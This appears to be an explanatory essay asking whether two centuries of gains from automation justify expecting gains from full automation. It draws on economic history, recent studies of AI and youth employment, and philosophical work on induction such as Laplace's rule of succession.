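# Does a long record of benefits from automation justify expecting benefits from full automation?

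## What does the argument from automation's record claim?

Automation is the transfer of tasks from people to machines. It has gone on for more than two centuries, in weaving, farming, factories and offices, while wages and living standards in the industrial countries have risen many times over. Anton Korinek's lecture *The economics of transformative AI* puts living standards in advanced countries at about 20 times their level before the Industrial Revolution. Investors, bankers and some economists now point to that record as a reason to expect good results from artificial intelligence (AI). The hardest case for their reasoning is full automation, a state nobody has observed, in which machines can do every economically valuable task that people can do.

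Reduced to its steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Past automation brought net benefits.
2. Full automation is more of the same process.
3. So full automation should bring net benefits too.

An undated essay from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, comes close to this form. Its argument is that machinery made people more productive and real incomes follow productivity, so machinery raised real incomes, and "the same will be true of robots."

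The word "net" in the first premise allows for heavy losses. Hand-weavers in early nineteenth-century Britain lost work and pay as the mechanized loom spread, but a defender of the argument can hold that everyone else gained more. Historians and economists dispute how large those gains were and how quickly they came, but the main difficulty is with the second premise. Even if every favourable figure about looms and tractors is correct, the conclusion may not follow, because whatever turned those machines into higher wages may stop operating once machines can do everything.

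A remark by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, shows how that could happen. In May 2026 he said that if machines take over 90% of a job, the other 10% expands to fill the worker's day and the worker becomes about ten times as productive (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*). If machines do a share *a* of the job, the worker spends all their hours on the rest, and customers buy everything produced, then output per worker rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*). That is 2 when machines do half the job, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. At 100% the formula is undefined, because there is no human part left to expand. A forecaster who saw the gains grow from 2 to 10 to 100 could not tell from them what would happen at full automation.

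Bank of America's economists told clients in May 2026 that AI is more powerful than electricity or the internet, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in Fortune. Even if they are right, the second premise could still hold. It fails only if the causes through which automation raises incomes change, and a more powerful technology may raise incomes through the same causes as a less powerful one.

### The basic terms

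A task is one piece of work within a job. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the example of a portfolio manager, who sorts emails, drafts financial models, coaches junior staff and looks after clients. Software that sorts the emails automates one of these tasks but leaves the job in place.

A machine complements labour if it raises the value of human work, and substitutes for labour if it lowers that value. The spreadsheet complemented financial analysts by letting them test twenty scenarios in an afternoon. The self-checkout kiosk mostly substitutes for cashiers. In Tawil's illustration, four kiosks and one attendant replace four cashiers, which raises output per worker but reduces employment. One machine can do both, as the kiosk does when it replaces cashiers but creates work for repair technicians.

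The labour share is the fraction of national income paid for work. If a bakery has 100 dollars left after buying flour and fuel and pays 60 of them in wages, its labour share is 60%. If its income then doubles to 200 dollars, a drop in the share to 40% still raises total wages to 80 dollars, but a drop to 10% cuts them to 20. One can therefore infer little about wages from a falling labour share without knowing how fast income is growing.

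Living standards are what people can consume and enjoy, such as food, housing, medical care and free time. A retired couple with a good pension has a high living standard without earning a wage.

A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, spreads through most industries and changes how they work. *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, an essay from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), says that 5% of American factories ran their machines on electricity at the start of the twentieth century, and that by 1930 electricity supplied almost 80% of manufacturing power. The essay adds that a real general-purpose technology "expands the frontier of useful work". Electricity did, but making this part of the definition assumes what is in dispute about AI, at least if "useful work" means work for people.

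Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do every task people can do. Given a suitable body, such a system could file a family's taxes, cook its dinner and mend its boiler. Companies sometimes use a less demanding definition. OpenAI's charter, which Korinek quotes, refers to systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", so a system could meet that definition without being able to do all the work people do. Korinek estimates that purely cognitive work makes up only 10 to 20% of the economy, so a system that could do all of it would still be a long way from full automation.

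A regime change is a change in the causes of a pattern, after which the old pattern no longer predicts what will happen. Suppose a sandwich shop beside a growing factory sells more lunches every year for twenty years. Once the factory closes, those sales figures no longer predict next year's.

Korinek thinks the economy has been through one regime change of this sort and may be near another. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was scarce, and an extra worker produced roughly what that worker ate. Then machines and technology grew faster than the population, and labour became scarce, which pulled wages up. If a company can add labour by starting up another server farm or building another robot, that scarcity ends. He says the central place of labour in the economy "was just an empirical regularity for the past 200 years."

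This directly denies the second premise. It is useful because it identifies what caused the record and the condition under which that cause would stop. It doesn't establish that the condition will ever hold, and Korinek acknowledges that many bottlenecks, some still unknown, could slow things down.

### Wages, living standards and control

"Net benefits" can mean at least three things: rising wages, rising living standards, and machines that stay under human control, meaning that people can direct, correct and switch them off. Through the industrial period the three mostly went together, because wages paid for most households' consumption and a machine that needed an operator had someone who could stop it. This makes it easy to treat them as a single good outcome with one long record.

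Full automation could raise living standards without raising wages or preserving human control. Korinek expects it to make output grow very fast and wages collapse, with the value going to the owners of capital or to consumers, depending on how a society arranges things. If the value reaches people broadly, the argument from the record fails for wages but succeeds for living standards. Output and consumption might also climb for decades while people lose the ability to understand or reverse the machines' decisions, in which case the argument would succeed for living standards but fail for control.

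Evidence for one kind of benefit is thus weak evidence for the others. Speaking alongside Amodei, Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, cited agriculture, electricity and the internet and concluded that life is "in general better", even if people in a town that loses its factory may disagree. He was talking about living standards. The a16z essay is about jobs, pay and output. Even if its figures on farmhands and bookkeepers are all correct, they are almost no evidence about whether people can keep control of machines that no longer depend on them.

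### What "final stage" can mean

The final stage is the stretch of automation in which machines take over the last tasks that still need people. Writers have different events in mind when they picture its end:

- **Capability:** the last task becomes automatable, at whatever price.
- **Cost:** machines become cheaper than people at every task.
- **Direction:** machines run without a person setting their goals, checking their work or approving their decisions.

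These events need not happen together. A robot that cleans a hotel room as well as any cleaner but costs 200 dollars a room would make the task automatable without affecting the cleaner's job. At 2 dollars a room it would affect the job, because, as Korinek explains, competition drives the wage for a job towards the cost of the machine that can do it. *AGI will not make labor worthless* extends the argument from history to the capability endpoint, arguing that the old fear that labour will lose its value is probably mistaken even for an AGI able to do any human task. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what the AGI costs to run.

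Machines may also run without direction well before they can do everything. Bank of America Institute's *Adaptability is the new job security* (2026) contrasts the AI of 2023 and 2024 with "agentic" AI, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement. Analysts used to treat AI as a tool for workers and assumed a person would stay involved; they now have to consider AI as the worker, possibly with no person involved. Conversely, a company whose machines could do every task more cheaply than people could still keep a human board with the power to shut them down, because full automation means that machines *can* do the board's work, whether or not anyone gives it to them.

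Forecasts about wages depend mainly on cost, and forecasts about control depend mainly on direction. Living standards depend on how much the machines produce and who receives it.

### Who argues from history now

David George, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, published the a16z essay on 5 May 2026. He argues mainly against the "lump-of-labor" fallacy, the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so any work a machine does is lost to people. George replies that human wants keep growing and that cheaper production has always led people to want new things. The share of American workers who farmed fell from about a third in the early twentieth century to about 2% by 2017, and people found work in factories, offices and hospitals instead. By his count, spreadsheets eliminated about a million bookkeeping jobs and created about 1.5 million jobs for financial analysts. Travel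 agencies employ half as many people as in 2000, but those who remain earn 99% of the average wage, up from 87%. George concludes, "It's happened before, and it will almost certainly happen again."

Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’* that the firm has invested billions across the AI industry. A public that sees AI as a job-killer is bad for those investments. Lichtenberg adds, fairly, that this doesn't make the argument wrong.

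A more serious weakness is that the reply to the lump-of-labour fallacy answers only half the worry. Unlimited wants guarantee unlimited demand for goods and services, but they guarantee demand for people only while goods and services need people to make them. George writes that automation strips out the repetitive layer and moves human work "up the stack", which presupposes a higher layer that machines haven't reached. This is a reasonable reading of history for AI that does part of what people do, but for full automation it assumes the second premise.

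Bank of America's economists make a more guarded case. In a report of 28 April 2026, summarized in Lichtenberg (2026), *BofA throws cold water on AI apocalypse panic*, they find that the "Armageddon narrative" about AI fits poorly with economic theory and the evidence so far. They cite the fall in farm employment, the finding that 60% of today's American jobs are of kinds that did not exist in 1940, and International Labour Organization estimates that AI could assist workers in 13% of the world's jobs and fully automate only 2.3%. According to PYMNTS's *BofA Economists See AI Creating New Types of Jobs*, two of the bank's economists, Claudio Irigoyen and Antonio Gabriel, had already said in March that a large productivity gain would raise total output even if labour's share of income fell.

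The bank's favourite example is the cash machine. It took over the counting of banknotes and made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers. But Lichtenberg, drawing on the essayist David Oks, adds that once customers could bank by phone, they needed branches less and teller employment fell steeply. A forecaster who extrapolated from the cash machine's first decades would have been wrong about the next stage of automation in the same occupation. One occupation proves nothing about a whole economy, where former tellers can find other work, but it shows that "more of the same" needs checking even when the next step is small. The bank calls agentic AI a more disruptive force than earlier AI and concedes that it can't fully answer whether the jobs will come back. Its optimism covers AI that leaves most of each job to people, so reading it as a forecast about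 full automation would go too far.

### Three groups of opinion

Tawil sorts the debate over AI and jobs into three loose groups.

The *alarmed* expect AI to replace much of white-collar labour over roughly the next decade. They reason that AI will soon be able to complete most tasks in most white-collar professions, that employers will adopt it quickly because it is cheap and works around the clock, and that new jobs will not make up for the losses. Tawil places Amodei, Korinek and Sam Altman of OpenAI in this group.

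The *patient* group expects AI to displace and complement workers gradually, over several decades or longer. They point to what AI still can't do, its unreliability, and the time it takes to rebuild organizations around a new technology. Factories, for example, took more than forty years to make full use of electricity. This group includes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology", and the economist Daron Acemoglu.

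The *excited* expect AI to create more opportunities for human work than it eliminates. They think jobs will shift towards the tasks that only people can do, cheaper goods will leave customers with money to spend on other people's services, and new kinds of business will appear. Some trust the market to bring this about. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, has written that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will". Others, like the economist David Autor, think this outcome is possible but depends on policy and on how companies choose to use AI.

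Tawil thinks the groups disagree about how fast AI will improve and spread, and about how strongly it will create new work. Fathom's *Old Playbooks, New Disruption* recounts that Altman has since said he no longer expects a "jobs apocalypse", because the entry-level losses he had anticipated did not appear. This changes his forecast for the next few years but not his view of the eventual outcome.

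The alarmed reject the second premise because they think AI differs from earlier technologies both in degree (it is faster and broader) and in kind (earlier machines left people an obvious role, such as operating them). The patient accept the premise for the coming decades, mostly because they think full automation is far off, so they have little need to say what would happen under it. The excited accept it outright, but much of their case depends on there being tasks that machines can't do. Their claim most likely to hold under full automation is that richer customers will pay for human company and craft, because a customer who wants a human therapist won't accept an equally skilled machine.

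Tawil's scheme measures only the effect on workers, so it can't classify someone who expects high wages and a loss of control, or low wages and comfortable lives. Matthew Barnett, a startup founder whom Tawil counts among the alarmed, puts the chance that wages will fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These estimates are only about wages, and a household with enough income from other sources could live well even if wages fell that far.

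## How good has the record of automation been?

Over two centuries, wages and living standards have risen about as much as defenders of the argument from history claim, but the gains came late and some groups of workers never received them. Economic historians have data on pay, working hours, jobs and consumption but no comparable data on human control over machines, so they can test the argument only where "benefit" means wages or living standards.

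### Wages, hours and farm work since 1800

Britain industrialized first, and its figures go back furthest. *Engels' pause* (Allen 2009) compares output per worker with the real wage (adjusted for the cost of living). Its figures imply that from 1780 to 1900 output per worker grew to about 2.8 times its starting level and the real wage to about 2.5 times. If Britain was typical, most of the twentyfold rise in living standards that Korinek reports came after 1900.

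Working hours fell as well. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, cite an estimate that employees in the highly industrialized western economies worked about 2,950 hours a year in 1870 and 1,500 in 1998. Annual earnings therefore understate the improvement in wages, because hourly pay rose faster. A worker whose yearly earnings double while their hours halve earns four times as much per hour.

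Farming is probably the best case for the argument from history. It employed 36% of the British workforce in 1801, according to Allen, and employs about 1% today. The decline that George describes in the United States started from a much higher level, with roughly three-quarters of workers farming in 1800. Machines took over most of the work in what had been the largest American industry, and wages still rose. Vickers and Ziebarth (2019), in *Lessons for Today from Past Periods of Rapid Technological Change*, treat this movement off the land as a success that was not guaranteed, in which large numbers of people suffered only temporary harm.

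### Engels' pause

Almost all of Britain's nineteenth-century wage growth came after 1840. Between 1780 and 1840 output per worker rose 46% but the real wage only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900 output per worker rose 90% and the real wage 123%. Allen calls the period of lagging wages "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book described the poverty of English workers amid growing industrial wealth. Allen's annual growth rates show when wages stood still:

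| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Someone who started work at fifteen in 1800 would have been forty-five before the average wage began to rise. The owners of capital did much better. In the late eighteenth century, wages made up about 60% of national income and profits about 20%. By the middle of the nineteenth century, the wage share had fallen to around half and the profit share had risen to more than 40%. The wage share didn't return to its old level until about 1900.

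Allen explains both the pause and its end with one model. New technology raised the demand for capital, and because capital was scarce, the return on it rose from about 10% a year to more than 20%. Its owners reinvested part of these profits. Once the stock of capital had caught up with what the technology required, wages rose in line with output. More capital raised wages because the new mills and railways needed people to run them.

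Living standards may have improved even less than wages did. Mokyr and colleagues cite a review by the historian Hans-Joachim Voth, who concluded that workers got their modest wage gains in exchange for longer and harder hours in more dangerous workplaces. Many also moved to cities, where people died younger. Vickers and Ziebarth draw on research implying that coal smoke explains about a third of the extra deaths in British cities.

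Not everyone accepts that there was a pause. Gregory Clark, another economic historian, thinks that wages grew faster and output more slowly than in the series Allen uses, which would make workers the main winners of the Industrial Revolution. Allen finds neither of Clark's series convincing. Crafts (2022) raises a later challenge in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, finding in newer data that labour's share of national income changed little. Wages roughly kept pace with productivity relative to the prices of what workers produced but fell behind relative to the prices of what they bought, so a mill hand's pay might have bought much more cotton cloth but hardly any more bread.

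Allen argues that profits absorbed the gains for decades. Crafts argues that the gains were modest, and that workers saw less of them because of the prices they paid as consumers. Other historians blame the pause on bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws (tariffs that kept grain expensive until 1846). If they are right, the pause was partly bad luck and is weaker evidence about automation. But Allen and Crafts agree that the purchasing power of wages lagged behind output. Mokyr and colleagues note that, by many estimates, wages took longer than an average working lifetime to reflect the growth in productivity.

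### Who lost, and why the gains spread

In *The Technology Trap* (2019), Carl Benedikt Frey writes that the losses fell mainly on skilled craftsmen with middling incomes. Children could tend many of the early textile machines, so mill owners could replace adult artisans with much cheaper labour. Frey distinguishes technologies that replace workers from enabling technologies, which let workers produce more or do new things. He argues that enabling technologies dominated for much of the twentieth century, when electrified factories needed large numbers of semi-skilled operators, but that computers have again removed many middle-income jobs since about 1980.

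Mokyr and colleagues give a similar account of the early losses. Factory wages rose while the incomes of most home-based workers and independent artisans fell, and hand-weavers and frame knitters lost their trades within a generation. The weavers' children could become engineers or telegraph operators, which was a real gain, but not for the people who had borne the loss.

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that ordinary workers have shared in higher productivity only when two conditions held: technology made workers more useful to employers, instead of just replacing or monitoring them, and workers had enough power to claim part of the gain. Britain met neither condition in the early nineteenth century. Later, railways and new industries created demand for many kinds of skill, while trade unions and wider voting rights gave workers more bargaining power.

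This explanation competes with Allen's, in which saving and investment end the pause without any political reform. It is hard to tell from British history alone which is right, since investment, union membership and the right to vote all expanded during the century. But the two lead to different forecasts. If Acemoglu and Johnson are right, automation reliably raised wages only in combination with certain institutions and certain kinds of machine, so a forecaster would have to ask whether both will still be present.

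### New work, and a change after 1987

Many displaced workers, or their children, found kinds of jobs that had not existed before. The Census Bureau keeps an index of the job titles that people in the United States report, and adds titles as new specialties appear. In *New Frontiers* (2024), David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller compared editions of the index from 1940 to 2018 to date new kinds of work. They estimated that about 60% of workers were in specialties introduced since 1940, the figure that Bank of America's economists cite.

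To find out where new work comes from, the study also compared the text of patents with descriptions of occupations. It counted a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks that workers perform, and as augmentation, meaning that it complements the occupation's output, if it resembled what the occupation produces. New job titles appeared faster in occupations with more augmentation and more slowly in those with more automation. New work has therefore depended on augmentation arriving alongside automation. A review of AI research from Brookings, a think tank in Washington, cites the study as a reason to think that AI, too, could create occupations missing from today's data.

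In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated the size of these two forces across the American economy. They call the loss of demand for labour when machines take over tasks "displacement", and the gain when new tasks for people appear "reinstatement". From 1947 to 1987, displacement reduced labour demand by about 0.48% a year and reinstatement raised it by about 0.47%, so the two almost cancelled out and wages could grow with productivity. From 1987 to 2017, displacement rose to about 0.70% a year while reinstatement fell to about 0.35%, a net loss of 0.35% a year, or roughly 10% over thirty years.

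These are inferences, because nobody counts tasks directly. Acemoglu and Restrepo adjust the labour share in each industry for changes in wages and in the price of capital, then treat an unexplained fall as displacement and an unexplained rise as reinstatement. An industry's labour share can also fall because a few companies gain the power to charge more, or because firms move work abroad, so some of what they attribute to automation may have one of these causes instead. Still, *New Frontiers* uses a different method and reaches a compatible result. It finds that the harm from automation to labour demand has grown over the past four decades, while the boost from augmentation hasn't.

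The recent part of the record has been bad for some workers. In *Automation Anxiety*, Daniel Akst reports estimates by Michael Greenstone and Adam Looney that the median earnings of American men aged 25 to 64 fell by 28% after inflation between 1969 and 2009, and by 66% for those without a high school diploma. Machines can't explain the whole fall, because trade, immigration and early retirement contributed, and much of it reflects men who left the workforce. Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause* (2019) compares these decades with early industrial Britain, where typical wages also stagnated despite rapid technological progress and high profits.

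If the balance shifted around 1987, a forecaster can't treat the period since 1800 as a single pattern. The shift happened decades before AI could draft a contract or write software, so it isn't evidence about full automation. Output and average living standards kept rising after 1987, but the link between that growth and the demand for labour weakened.

### Alarms that did not come true

People have repeatedly predicted that machines would cause mass unemployment, and defenders of the argument from history often cite these failed predictions. Most were wrong about the total demand for labour but right about something narrower.

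Between 1811 and 1816 the Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in several counties. Mokyr and colleagues find that their motives were mixed, although the usual story is that they feared machinery would leave workers destitute. In Nottingham the main grievances were low pay and working practices, and in Lancashire the machines were a convenient target in a dispute with employers. Only the wool-croppers of Yorkshire were clearly trying to slow mechanization. Machinery did not cause mass unemployment, but skilled workers whose trades were about to be mechanized were right to fear destitution.

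In 1821 the economist David Ricardo added a chapter to his *Principles of Political Economy* withdrawing his earlier view that machinery benefited everyone. He now thought it could make part of the population "redundant" and leave labourers worse off. He reasoned that employers pay wages from a limited fund of capital, so an employer with £1,000 who spends £400 on a machine has only £600 left for wages. Ricardo regarded this as a special case and expected higher productivity to increase saving, and eventually the demand for labour. Few economists now accept his wage fund theory, but on Allen's figures wages were flat when he wrote and began to rise only after about 1830.

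Unlike the others on this list, John Maynard Keynes was optimistic. His 1930 essay described "technological unemployment" as a temporary problem of adjustment and predicted that within a century living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher, with people working perhaps fifteen hours a week. Rich countries have already reached his range for living standards. His prediction about hours failed, although it followed a real trend. The working week in American manufacturing fell from 59.6 hours in 1900 to 50.6 in 1930. Mokyr and colleagues calculate that at this rate it would have reached 25.4 hours by 2015, but it is still around 40.

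**The automation scare of the 1960s.** American unemployment reached 7% in the early 1960s while factory output grew quickly, and many people blamed automation. Akst describes a 1963 photograph in *Life* magazine of a machine tool, the Milwaukee-Matic, surrounded by the 18 workers it could replace. The economist Robert Heilbroner warned that machines would soon take over office filing, checking and calculating, and gradually make human labour redundant. He also doubted that people could find enough to buy as they grew richer. He belonged to the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, which called for a guaranteed income because it thought the link between jobs and incomes was breaking.

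Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, replied that people would easily find ways to spend the money. He was right about that but overestimated how much they would have. His forecast of the average family's income in 2006 comes to more than $200,000 in the dollars of Akst's day, because he did not foresee that middle-class incomes would stagnate. A government commission made the most accurate forecast in 1966. It rejected the idea that technology was causing much of the unemployment, but warned that progress might leave behind people with little education. Between 1960 and 2009, the share of men outside the formal workforce tripled to 18%.

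In 1995 Jeremy Rifkin, a writer on technology and work, approvingly quoted a union leader who thought that within thirty years as little as 2% of the world's workforce might be enough to produce everything people demanded. In 2025 most adults were still working.

This history is a good reason to distrust confident dates for mass unemployment, but it is weaker evidence about full automation. Mokyr and colleagues explain that past alarms failed because early machines could replace only a limited number of human activities, and because they raised the demand for mechanics, supervisors, accountants and, later, workers in new industries. Nineteenth-century machines could not reason, read, hear or make quick decisions. Although Mokyr and colleagues are generally sceptical of alarm, they wrote in 2015 that it was "frighteningly plausible" that AI and robotics would make this time different, while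 recalling how often others had said so.

### What AI has done to employment so far

Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, economists have been looking for early effects of generative AI, which produces text, code and images. They have found no economy-wide loss of jobs, but they disagree about whether AI is making it harder for young people to start a career.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the American payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could affect and divided them into fifths. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by 4% in the most exposed fifth. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers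 in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs (89% of its starting level instead of 110%). A year earlier, this gap was 15%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

Most of the change came from companies hiring fewer young people, with little sign of extra departures. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where they use it mainly to complement their own work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) suggest in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that AI is good at applying knowledge already written down in textbooks and manuals, which is much of what a new graduate offers. They suggest it is worse at replacing what people learn through experience.

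They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it predates ChatGPT, and it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. But it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology companies or control for remote work.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same problem in official survey data and didn't find it. They examined unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, when a new class enters the job market and unemployment in this group is usually highest. Their unemployment rate did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't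 actively looking made the rate almost two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

The two results can both be true. A graduate who fails to find a programming job and takes one in a shop disappears from the payrolls of an exposed occupation without becoming unemployed. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026), a study from the US Census Bureau, suggests that this happens. It gives each college major an exposure score based on the jobs its graduates usually take. In the September version, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points for the most exposed new graduates and their earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. The drop in employment is harder to reconcile with Fairlie and Wu, although a problem confined to a few majors could be too small to show up in the average for all graduates.

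Remote work is the main rival explanation. The Daily Upside's *Don't Blame AI for Youth Unemployment* reports a Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimate that remote work accounts for 64% of the rise in unemployment among young graduates since the pandemic, because managers find it hard to train beginners remotely. Another Census Bureau paper, *You're (not) Hired*, finds that early-career hiring fell in AI-exposed industries across most of the economy, starting immediately after ChatGPT appeared. But it also finds that some shifts began around the start of the pandemic.

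Brookings concludes that the evidence is inconclusive and that claims of harm to particular groups are premature. It notes that different measures of exposure rank the same occupations differently, that exposed jobs differ in how much companies over-hired during the pandemic, and that fewer than one in five American firms were using AI. Some later findings support that caution. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that an October analysis by Yale's Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment. In Canada, monthly hiring of young people fell more in jobs with low exposure to AI (from 4% to 3.3%) than in jobs where AI could more easily replace them (from 3.2% to 3%), according to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*.

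NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a study of American firms in which the companies that invested most in AI increased their entry-level staff by 12% in the two years after adopting it. Companies that spend heavily on AI may be growing quickly for other reasons, so this doesn't show that AI created the jobs.

German data look more like the ADP results. The ifo Institute in Munich found that full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in the most exposed occupations fell by 14% between mid-2022 and early 2026, while total employment in those occupations rose by 1.8%, according to ABC Color's *Los jóvenes, los primeros en notar el impacto de la IA* (2026). Eurofound, an agency of the European Union, had reported in September that the evidence did not confirm a disproportionate effect on the young. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a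 los empleos de entrada* (2026) explains that Eurofound studied mainly people aged 15 to 29 across the Union and sorted occupations by actual use of AI instead of potential exposure. Those averages could easily hide a loss confined to the youngest workers in one country.

Some workers who already had jobs have also been harmed. In October Goldman Sachs analysed a survey of more than 15,000 Americans laid off between 2016 and 2025. The survey doesn't record whether people lost their jobs to AI, so the bank inferred it from their occupation, the use of AI in their industry and whether the employer had abolished the position. Since 2025, those it classed as probably displaced by AI have taken about a month longer than others to find work and been about 10 percentage points more likely to be jobless a year later, according to Infobae's *Los despedidos de trabajos expuestos a la IA tardan un mes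 más* (2026). The bank's economist, Pierfrancesco Mei, judged these effects similar in size to those of earlier waves of technology, which also did lasting damage to the workers they displaced.

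## When does a run of good outcomes justify predicting another?

Wages and living standards have risen alongside automation over the long run, despite some decades without gains and the destruction of some trades. Predicting from this record that full automation will raise them too is an induction, an inference from observed cases to an unobserved one. Inductions range from nearly certain to reckless, and the length of the record is often a poor guide to how reliable one is.

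### Hume, Russell and Goodman

In the eighteenth century, the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what justifies any inference from past outcomes to future ones. Bread has always nourished people, but logic alone can't rule out that the next loaf will poison them, because there is no contradiction in supposing it will. Nature's past regularity can't justify the inference either, because using it to predict future regularity assumes the step that needs justifying. Hume concluded that people expect the familiar to continue out of habit, but he didn't advise them to stop.

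Bertrand Russell illustrated the danger of predicting from past outcomes in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). A chicken that a man has fed every day of its life expects food when it sees him, until the day he wrings its neck. Its record of meals is longest on the morning it dies, so more data of the same kind would not have helped. The man fed the chicken because he meant to eat it, and the chicken could not have learned this by counting meals.

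In the 1950s, the American philosopher Nelson Goodman sharpened the problem with an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second rule implies that any emerald first examined after the date will be blue.

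Any finite record fits multiple rules that give different predictions. The series 2, 4, 6, 8 fits both 2*n* and 2*n* − (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4), because the extra product is zero for the first four terms. For the fifth term, the first rule gives 10 and the second gives −14. Similarly, two centuries of economic history fit "automation raises wages" and "automation raises wages until machines can do everything" equally well.

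Most people rightly dismiss grue because nothing happens to emeralds on the chosen date. A break at full automation is harder to dismiss because it has a proposed cause, which is that employers would no longer need anyone's labour. A closer comparison is a pan of water on a stove. Someone who had only seen its temperature climb steadily from 20 to 90 degrees would expect it to pass 100, but it stops there because the water boils.

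### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to put a number on the next case. Suppose that every trial has the same unknown chance *p* of success, and that before the first trial all values of *p* from 0 to 1 are equally plausible. The chance of *n* successes in a row is then the average of *p*ⁿ over all those values, which is 1/(*n* + 1). The chance of *n* + 1 successes in a row is 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next trial succeeds, given that the first *n* did:

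(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

After 10 good stages of automation, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 11/12, or about 92%, that the next stage will also go well. After *n* good stages, the chance that the next *m* all go well is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1), so the chance of 10 more good stages after the first 10 is 11/21, or about 52%. If full automation is many stages away, the chance that every stage up to and including it goes well is much lower than 92%.

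The rule assumes what statisticians call exchangeability, which means that the order of the cases carries no information. Someone who received the ten results on shuffled cards would have to draw the same conclusion as someone who watched them happen in sequence. This assumption is reasonable for draws from a well-mixed urn but not for glasses of wine from a single barrel, because each glass leaves less for the next. If the drinker can see that the barrel is almost empty, ten full glasses are weak evidence that the eleventh will be full.

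Automation resembles the barrel in that each wave takes tasks from the stock that people still perform, and the final stage uses it up. A forecaster can't treat that stage as interchangeable with earlier waves, because it is defined by coming last. New tasks have kept adding to the stock, however, and Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that between 1947 and 1987 they replaced tasks almost as fast as machines took them over. While that continues, Laplace's rule gives a fair first guess about the next ordinary wave, but a poor one about a stage at which new tasks no longer replace the automated ones.

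Laplace knew that his rule was only a starting point. He applied it to the sunrise, took recorded history to be 5,000 years long, and got odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise tomorrow. He added that the odds were far better for anyone who understood what makes the sun rise.

### How many trials does the record contain?

A forecaster who wants to use the rule has to decide what counts as a trial. If some trials failed, the general form is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *s* is the number of successes. The answer for the next trial then depends heavily on the method of counting:

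| What counts as a trial | Good outcomes | Chance for the next |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 200 years, if all count as good | 200 of 200 | 99.5% |
| Each of five waves of technology | 5 of 5 | 86% |
| Each of Allen's four periods of British wages | 3 of 4 | 67% |
| The industrial era as a whole | 1 of 1 | 67% |
| Full automation itself | none yet | 50% |

Two hundred years of wage data amount to far fewer than 200 independent observations. A year of rising wages usually follows another because the same factories, banks and laws are still there, so the second year adds little information. Statisticians use an approximate correction: if the correlation between one year and the next is *r*, and it fades steadily over longer gaps, then *n* years provide about as much information about the average as *n*(1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*) independent years. With a correlation of 0.9, two centuries are equivalent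 to between 10 and 11 independent years. Adding more countries provides less information than it would if their histories were independent, because Britain, Germany and the United States adopted much the same machines and traded with one another.

Waves of technology are a better unit, but counting them takes judgment. Mechanized textiles, steam and railways, electricity, farm machinery and computers make five, though another historian could defend three or eight. If Korinek is right that the scarcity of labour explains the wage gains of the whole period, even five may be too many, because the industrial era would be closer to a single long trial of a labour-scarce economy.

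All these figures except the last refer to partial automation. There is even less evidence about human control, since most machines of the past two centuries needed people to run them, so their history doesn't show what happens without human operators.

### Which theories the failed alarms refute

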